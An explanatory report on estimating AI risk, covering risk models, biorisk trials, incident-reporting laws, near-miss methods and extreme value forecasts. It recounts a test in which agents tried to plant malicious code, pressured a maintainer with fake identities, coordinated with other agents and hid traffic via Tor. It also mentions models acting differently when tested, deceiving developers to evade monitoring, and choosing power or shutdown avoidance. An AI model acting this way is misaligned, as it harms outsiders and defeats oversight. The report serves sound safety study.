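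*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues) has assessors place each possible harm in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, rather than give precise figures. Assessors identify the harms by working systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect, and tracing paths from these to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method's likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. The bands span orders of magnitude, which reflects the imprecision of the evidence but makes them hard to use when a risk is near a threshold.

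### Estimates of biological risk

For biological attacks, researchers have tried both asking experts for the overall risk and combining estimates for the separate steps. The Forecasting Research Institute took the first approach in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind systems such as ChatGPT.) The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that LLMs had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

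*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates harm from a test result, using historical cases and expert judgement. It supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help to plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the assumed severity. An online summary of the report gives somewhat lower figures, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians, but all their forecasts were highly uncertain.

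### A laboratory trial

Both biological estimates depend on how much an LLM helps people with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading LLMs with safety filters switched off. Nobody received instructions for the procedures.

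The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not distinguish a moderate benefit from none. The researchers therefore pooled results across all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could have been anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it, although they put the chance of at least some benefit at about 85%.

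For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group than in the other group reached the stage, which also suggests a small benefit. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The uncertainty in this multiplier has a large effect on a risk estimate. If the first step in the cyberattack example had the same multiplier and range, the estimated yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack would be 0.95%, with a range of 0.50% to 1.7%. A regulator with a 1% limit would approve the system on the central estimate and reject it on the upper one. This multiplier came from a randomized trial, but most inputs to AI risk models are guesses.

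Hong and colleagues note that leading LLMs already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert raised the yearly risk fivefold under assumptions that included success on such a test. The trial suggests that these scores poorly predicted what beginners could do in the laboratory. It doesn't show how much the same models would help trained biologists, who might make better use of them, and it provides little evidence about the more capable models released since.

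The trial also made it possible to check the judgement of forecasters. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
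| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected LLMs to more than double the success rate. Virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, however, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

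Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that LLMs made success five times as likely, they would put the chance at 0.7%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to an attack. A risk model that multiplied the total risk by five would have left out the other obstacles.

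### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose that, in the cyberattack example, an analyst looks up how often attackers succeed at each step in general, ignoring whether they succeeded at the earlier steps, and finds 10%, 20% and 5%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.1 successful attacks a year (100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05). But 20 of the 100 attempts might come from skilled groups, who succeed at the three steps 50%, 100% and 25% of the time, and the other 80 from amateurs, who always fail. The averages would be the same, but the skilled groups would succeed 2.5 times a year (20 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.25), so the analyst's estimate would be 25 times too low.

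Errors in the inputs can be related too. If each of the three probabilities might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total will usually be within a factor of about three of the true value. If all three depend on the same judgement about how capable the AI is, they will be too high or too low together, and the total could be wrong by a factor of eight. In that case, a simulation that draws the inputs separately will make the result look more certain than it is.

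Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, which they consider rarely justified. Checking every relationship between inputs soon becomes impractical, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables influence which. It gives probabilities for each variable, conditional on the variables that influence it. The number of probabilities can grow exponentially as the network gets more complex, and a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to a wave of attacks.

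The nine cyber models use a simple version, in which the chance of completing each step depends on whether the previous step succeeded and on the AI's test score. This works only if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all the earlier steps did too. Each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about everything, every input in the run is pessimistic.

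### When experts disagree

In the first survey about the biology trial, the median forecast for the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median alone doesn't show that, for any limit between 0.005% and 1%, at least a quarter of the forecasters put the risk below it and at least a quarter put it above.

The width of an expert's range does not reliably show how much to trust the estimate. Murray and colleagues checked whether the cybersecurity experts whose estimates were furthest from the group's also gave the widest ranges, as someone aware of being an outlier might. Some did, but for others there was almost no relationship. Simulated experts disagreed less than the humans, but that may only be because they were five versions of one AI model.

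Researchers have suggested several ways to handle disagreement among experts. The simplest is to show it in the result, as the cyber models do by combining the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their best guesses. Publishing the individual estimates and reasons lets others see where experts disagree, as the two groups in the malware study did about the value of hacking exercises. Forecasters can also answer questions whose answers will soon be known, like those about the biology trial, so that modellers can learn whose judgement to trust.

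More trials would replace some of the guesswork, and the second survey suggests that they can bring experts' estimates closer together. After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, participants gave a much narrower range for the outbreak risk, but nobody knows whether that range is also more accurate. Trials are also slow and expensive, and for some threats they are impossible. For example, researchers cannot recruit a spy agency and randomly deny half its staff access to AI. Nor can trials measure the effect of models that do not exist yet.

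### Scenarios left out

Adding up the risk from a set of scenarios leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of. The nine cyber models favour attacks that have happened before, which makes data easier to find but tends to exclude new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. Murray and colleagues accept that wholly new threats would require a different approach. They measure harm only in dollars and do not claim that the nine scenarios add up to all cyber risk.

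Other simplifications push the estimates up. The researchers assumed that attackers could get round any safeguards on the AI and that defenders would not improve their methods in response. A developer who wanted to estimate residual risk would have to include both effects in the model. Because some of the errors raise the total and others lower it, the total cannot safely be used as an upper or lower limit.

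A systematic search like the one in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* should miss fewer scenarios, since assessors have to consider each capability even if nobody has suggested an attack that uses it. Murray and colleagues object that it can produce far too many scenarios to model in detail. As a reasonable compromise, assessors could place most scenarios in broad bands and run full simulations of the few that look worst. No search can guarantee a complete list, so anyone setting a threshold also has to allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong.

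### Pressure for a low figure

A developer who wants a low risk estimate can get one with modest changes to the assumptions. In the cyberattack example, reducing each of the three probabilities by 30% cuts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack from 0.67% to 0.23%. Experts disagree so widely that each change would be easy to defend. Lowering sigma from 2 to 1.5 has the same effect, and few people outside the company would notice. Selective evidence can also lower the estimate without any change to the calculation. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts worried about under-reporting, about developers publicising successes but not failures, and about AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

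Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, disclosure tiered by the sensitivity of the information, and institutions that maintain risk models. Outsiders could then change a doubtful input and see how much the result moves. Several of the paper's contributors, including Murray, also work on the models described above, so these criticisms come from people who want the method to succeed. A regulator could go further and set the scenarios and the most influential inputs before a developer runs the calculation, which would leave the developer less room to adjust them after seeing the result.

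A numerical forecast can also be shown to be wrong, which gives modellers a reason to be careful. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage from some kind of attack tenfold, and yearly losses barely change, reviewers can find the faulty assumption. It would be harder to show that a company was wrong if it had written only that damage would increase "significantly". But the check depends on good records, and Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved, even when other sources have confirmed that it was.

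## Estimating risk from recorded incidents and near misses

To estimate a risk from records, an analyst decides what counts as an event, collects reports and divides the number of events by the exposure. The analyst then calculates an interval around the rate, to show how far off it might be by chance, and estimates how likely each near miss was to end in harm. Every step is difficult for AI risks, but a British test in July 2026 produced unusually complete figures.

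### A rate from 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Staff then reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 runs. They found no evidence of resulting harm.

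An analyst could record this as 19 events, 10 events or one. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists a single incident. Runs are the best unit for a rate, because AISI published how many there were:

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%

The 95% interval around this figure is about 4% to 15%. (The method for calculating such an interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repeated samples.) The rate also varied a great deal between models:

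| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall 8% therefore depends on which models AISI happened to run most often.

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages with an offer to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. Ten linked runs provide less information than ten independent ones, so the true uncertainty is wider than 4% to 15%.

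The test conditions make the figure even harder to generalise. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Ordinary users meet few of these conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Multiplying 8% by the number of agents in use around the world would therefore not give a reliable estimate of incidents. The figure is more useful to other laboratories that plan to test the same models in the same way.

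### Public databases and reporting duties

Few records of AI incidents include the number of times the system was run. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the press and the public, and accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones. It is useful for finding kinds of failure that a risk modeller has missed. But it has no exposure figures, and it only includes events that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting.

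Governments have started to require reports from developers. California's Senate Bill 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
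- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the last of these four definitions can cover a near miss. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The British test seems to fall outside all four definitions, since nobody was hurt and the agents deceived strangers on the internet rather than Anthropic or OpenAI.

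New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same four definitions as California's law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators negotiated the stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

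The legislators gave up a definition of "safety incident" that matters more for near misses. In an earlier draft on the New York State Senate website, a reportable incident needed only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The draft did not require anyone to have been hurt, so a developer who learned of something like the British test would probably have had to report it.

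European law has a similar gap. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that all four categories of serious incident in the EU's AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Companies that sign the European Commission's code must consider near misses in their own risk assessments, but as of April 2026 Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI rules that required anyone to report them.

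The new laws will add little to the public record for some time. California and New York keep individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised totals, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Reports must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither law requires them to include how many runs or users the model had, which an analyst would need to turn the totals into rates.

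### Rules that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues tested how well such rules would work. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from rules in finance, public health and other fields. They then applied the criteria one by one to ten cases, asking what evidence people would have had at each point and whether it would have triggered a response. Five cases led to escalation, two to a milder alert and three to no action.

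In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) criticise the existing laws mainly because they mostly apply only after harm is confirmed. A developer may be the first to notice that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that a model has helped a user towards a biological weapon, but usually cannot see what that person does next. Gomez and Machado warn that under these laws the authorities will typically learn of such cases only after severe, irreversible harm has spread, when it may be too late to intervene.

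They propose that developers report three things immediately, even if no one has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. Other near misses would lead to an alert if they revealed a weakness that other systems might share. In one such case among the ten, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the potential harm from criminals exploiting the same weakness at 4 to 5.

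Rules that consider one incident at a time can also miss a large harm made up of small ones. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The researchers thought a single image might rate 2 or 3, but millions of them together would rate 4 or 5. EU rules for the financial sector already require companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

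Ten cases are a small sample. The researchers chose them, wrote the criteria and made the judgements themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. The exercise therefore shows how a rule can fail but not how often it would. Their point about lateness is stronger, because it rests on the wording of the laws and on what a developer can see. The existing rules do have advantages, since a death is easier to verify than an increased risk, and a broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. A short list of automatic triggers avoids most of that problem.

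Waiting for harm before reporting also makes the record less useful for estimating risk. If companies report only disasters, the record will be empty until the first one happens.

### What an empty record can show

An empty record does put an upper limit on a risk, provided that someone was watching. If a system has probability p of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of no disaster in n system-years (years of operation, added up across systems) is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance falls to 5%:

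(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. (The table above gives 8% for the five models without an event, rather than 3/44 or 7%, because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

To show that a risk is below one in 10,000 a year, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 system-years without an event, which would take a thousand systems 30 years. A single event during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

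Software is easy to copy, so a large developer could collect the data much faster. With 360,000 agents running at once, it would reach 30,000 system-years in a month. But the result would apply to each agent, not to the whole fleet. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the fleet would cause an average of 36 disasters a year. To show that the fleet's yearly risk was below one in 10,000, the developer would have to run it for 30,000 years. The agents' failures would not be independent either, because copies of one model share its flaws and might all fail in the same circumstances.

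The same calculation applies to nuclear power. A hundred reactors would have to run for 300 years without core damage to show that they meet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC therefore also studies events that stopped short of an accident.

### Weighing each near miss

Suppose an operator has had three near misses in two years. Engineers estimate that the first had a 0.01 chance of becoming an accident, the second 0.001 and the third 0.05. These figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of an accident given what had already gone wrong. The estimated accident rate is their sum divided by the time:

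(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.05) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.03 accidents a year

or about one every 33 years. The rule of three, applied to the same two years without an accident, could only have shown that the rate was probably below 1.5 a year.

The third near miss accounts for 82% of the total. If a reviewer put its probability at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the estimate would fall to one accident every 125 years. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only three events. With so few, the true rate of near misses might be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 a year, so the accident rate could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.09 a year even if the engineers had the average probability exactly right.

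The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed this method furthest. In 1979, it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program to look for events at American nuclear plants that could have led to severe core damage if other things had also failed. Its staff search inspection reports and the reports that plant operators file. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24.

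For each analysis, engineers take an existing risk model of the plant and enter the failures that happened (NRC, 1999). Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of one, and everything else keeps its usual chance of failing. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the other generator had a 2% chance of failing, and operators would then have had a 5% chance of losing cooling before they restored power, the conditional probability of core damage was 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000.

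When a component is out of order but nothing happens that would have required it, NRC staff calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. If a broken pump raises the yearly chance of core damage from 0.00001 to 0.00013 and stays broken for a month, it adds (0.00013 − 0.00001) ÷ 12, or one in 100,000, to the chance of core damage. The programme counts anything of one in a million or more as a precursor, and anything of one in 1,000 or more as a significant precursor.

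By 1999 the NRC had also set itself a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. This goal works much like a risk threshold, except that it limits near misses. A regulator could find that the industry had exceeded it before any reactor core had melted.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has published the programme's totals for 1969 to 2005. Staff evaluated 63,005 events and conditions and found 262 precursors. Subtracting the cumulative totals in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the number in each band:

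| Conditional probability of core damage | Precursors |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25 |

At the lowest probability in each band, all 262 precursors add up to 0.36 expected accidents, and the three worst contribute 0.30 of that. An analyst could therefore miss 200 of the mildest precursors with little effect on the estimate, but missing the three worst would reduce it to about 0.06.

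An AI regulator could copy only part of this method. Nuclear operators have to report far more than accidents, and the NRC can enter a failure into its models of their plants. For the malicious code in the British test, someone would have to estimate the chance that the maintainer would have approved it, that users would have installed it before anyone noticed, and that serious damage would have followed. AISI says the margin was narrow in several of its cases and depended on human vigilance, but it has not estimated any of these probabilities. Estimating them would take the same kind of expert judgement that goes into modelled estimates.

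### Heinrich's ratio

A simpler approach is to assume that minor and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 the safety specialist Frank Bird analysed about 1.7 million accident reports and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible harm. Safety managers still draw such ratios as a pyramid, with serious accidents at the top.

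If Heinrich was right, a company that recorded 600 harmless accidents should expect about two major injuries, and could prevent them by reducing the number of harmless accidents. Many workplaces have based their safety programmes on this principle. It makes some sense, because a loose handrail can cause a stumble one day and a fatal fall the next.

Critics doubt both the data and the inference. Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer, reported in 2011 that he could not find Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check the figures. The causes of small and large accidents also often differ, and measures that prevent slips and cuts do little to keep a distillation tower from overfilling. An overfilled tower led to the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. The panel that investigated BP's American refineries found that the company had wrongly taken low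 rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

Heinrich's defenders can reply that he was describing groups of similar accidents, not everything that goes wrong at a company. That is a fairer use of the ratio, but the figures would still differ for each kind of accident. The nuclear precursors do not form a pyramid at all, since the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 contains more than five times as many as the mildest band. (The regulator's screening may have removed some of the mild ones.)

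There has been no AI disaster from which to calculate a ratio of small incidents to large ones. A developer that used a ratio from factories would have no reason to think that a thousand leaked chat logs could help it estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic. A fixed ratio would also give companies an incentive to record fewer small incidents, since every missing report would lower the estimated risk of a large one.

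### Missing reports and short-lived models

Under-reporting makes any estimate based on recorded events too low. If people report only one event in ten, the true rate is ten times the recorded one, and a developer would need 300,000 system-years with no reported events to show that the risk is below one in 10,000. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers can see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. Aviation deals with this partly by requiring no-blame investigations of near misses.

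Some events go unreported because nobody notices them. AISI was not monitoring the runs in the British test as they happened, and general security monitoring caught the activity three days after it began. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Its announcement was one of a series in the summer of 2026, including one about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported two such disclosures by independent testers on a single day. The rise in reports could mean that agents were misbehaving more often or that people had started to look, and it is impossible to tell which from a count of incidents without a measure of exposure.

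Developers know how much people use their models, but they have published rates only occasionally, each with its own definitions. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues would like developers to publish such figures continuously, using shared definitions, with an alarm when a rate rises abnormally above its baseline.

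Even a complete record goes out of date. In the 1990s, NRC staff analysed precursors from 1982 and 1983 and cautioned that plants had since changed so much that some of those events had become far less likely or even impossible. Developers often replace AI models within months. A model in use for four months would need 90,000 copies running throughout to accumulate 30,000 system-years. Its successor may be safer, or more capable and more likely to misbehave, so evidence from the old model only partly applies to it. The rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenge in the same month differed by a factor of seven.

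AISI itself relied on an outdated record. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities improved.

### Near misses taken for successes

People also draw the wrong conclusion from near misses they know about. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had ended in success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three cases.

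In a further experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous conditions or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often the rover failed, but told only some participants about earlier near misses. Those told about the near misses were more likely to choose to drive. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

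*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments about hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The paper defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. If a safeguard instead worked as designed, some added confidence in it is reasonable, but usually not much. Even if three events each had a 5% chance of disaster, there would be an 86% chance of getting through all three without one, so a record of three safe outcomes is weak evidence that the danger was lower.

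The Space Shuttle shows how serious this mistake can be. In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. He noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

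Before Challenger's last launch, all 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. That record was not enough to tell whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. If the engineers' estimate was correct, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, and by the rule of three the risk could have been as high as one in eight. The near misses contained more information. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had never intended. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the seals could tolerate some erosion. On Challenger's last flight, a seal failed completely and all seven crew members died.

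NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, so the loss rate was about one in 68, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 560 to one in 19. The engineers' estimate falls inside that range. If management's estimate had been correct, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been less than one in a million. Columbia broke up because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

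## Allowing for events rarer and worse than any on record

NASA had seen both eroded seals and loose foam before either destroyed a shuttle. A disaster far worse than any on record may come without such warning. A modeller can include such a disaster only after thinking of it, and a modelled probability of one in a billion is unreliable if the reasoning behind it might be wrong. Statisticians and risk analysts have a correction for each of these problems, but each correction relies on further assumptions.

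### A heavy-tailed example

Suppose the damage from each incident follows a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The chance that an incident does more than x times the smallest possible damage is

P(damage > x) = 1 ÷ x^1.1

The exponent, 1.1, determines how quickly incidents become rarer as damage increases. This tail is heavier than the tail of the lognormal distribution in the cyberattack example. Half of all incidents do less than 1.9 times the minimum damage, but the average damage is 11 times the minimum (1.1 ÷ 0.1).

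The 1% of incidents that do more than 66 times the minimum damage account for about two-thirds of expected harm. The worst of 100 recorded incidents will often be around that size or somewhat larger (the median is about 92 times the minimum). But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 exceeds 66 times the minimum, and an analyst who averages them will then typically get about 3.8 times the minimum, roughly a third of the true average.

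Collecting more data improves the estimated average very slowly. Halving its typical error takes about 2,000 times as much data for this distribution, compared with four times as much for something like human height.

The analyst would not know the exponent either. A hundred incidents would narrow it only to between about 0.9 and 1.3. At 1.3 the average is 4.3 times the minimum, and at 1 or below it is infinite. Real harm has a ceiling, so when the formula gives an infinite average, the actual average depends on where that ceiling is. The ceiling also matters at 1.1. If the smallest incident kills one person, a tenth of expected deaths come from incidents that kill more than eight billion people, roughly the population of the world. The formula clearly stops applying before that point, but the analyst could not tell where from 100 small incidents.

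### Extrapolating from the largest observations

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. The pattern depends on whether the distribution's tail has an upper limit, thins out roughly exponentially, or thins out slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. An analyst can therefore fit a curve to only the largest observations and extend it to values that nobody has seen.

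Traffic engineers use this method to predict crashes from near-collisions. They measure the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another vehicle on a crossing path reaching it. A gap of zero would be a collision. Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the method in 2006 to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 gaps a week of less than two seconds, 100 of less than 1.5 seconds and 10 of less than one second. Gaps become ten times as rare with each half-second decrease. If that continues, there will be one gap a week of less than half a second and 0.1 a week that reach zero, which means a crash about every ten weeks. Engineers would have an estimate of the crash rate within weeks instead of waiting years for enough crashes.

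Heinrich used the same ratio of minor to major accidents for every workplace, but the engineers here estimate the ratio from the junction's own data. They still have to assume that crashes are more extreme versions of close calls. This may make their estimate of crashes too high, because alert drivers brake before a small gap becomes a collision, or too low, because a drunk driver may hit someone without any earlier near miss.

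The choice of scale also affects extrapolation to rarer incidents. In the Pareto example, one incident in 10 exceeds about 8 times the minimum damage and one in 100 exceeds 66 times. If an analyst plots damage against the logarithm of its rarity and extends a straight line through those two points, the estimate for one incident in 1,000 is 124 times the minimum. The true figure is 534 times, which the analyst would have got by plotting the logarithm of damage instead.

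### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A developer might test a language model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict failures in the larger set of prompts from the smaller one. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful response. A prompt that produces this response once in 10,000 attempts would look safe if the tester tried it once, but measuring the probability lets the tester count it as a near miss and know how close to failure it is.

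They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and a straight line on this scale means that it halves again each time prompts become ten times as rare. One prompt in 10,000 would then have at least a one in 100 chance of producing the harmful response, and one in 100,000 at least a one in 10 chance. Testing a thousand prompts once each would almost certainly produce no failures.

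Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote the prompts, up to 100,000 per substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

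Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the model prefer the bad option.

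The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have cost too much. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, although attackers change their methods when old ones fail. The forecasts cover only a model's behaviour, so comparing them with a risk threshold would also require an estimate of how much harm follows when a model gives out dangerous instructions.

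### Later tests of the method

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecast on real chatbot users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, this probability was higher for the worst prompt than the forecast had predicted.

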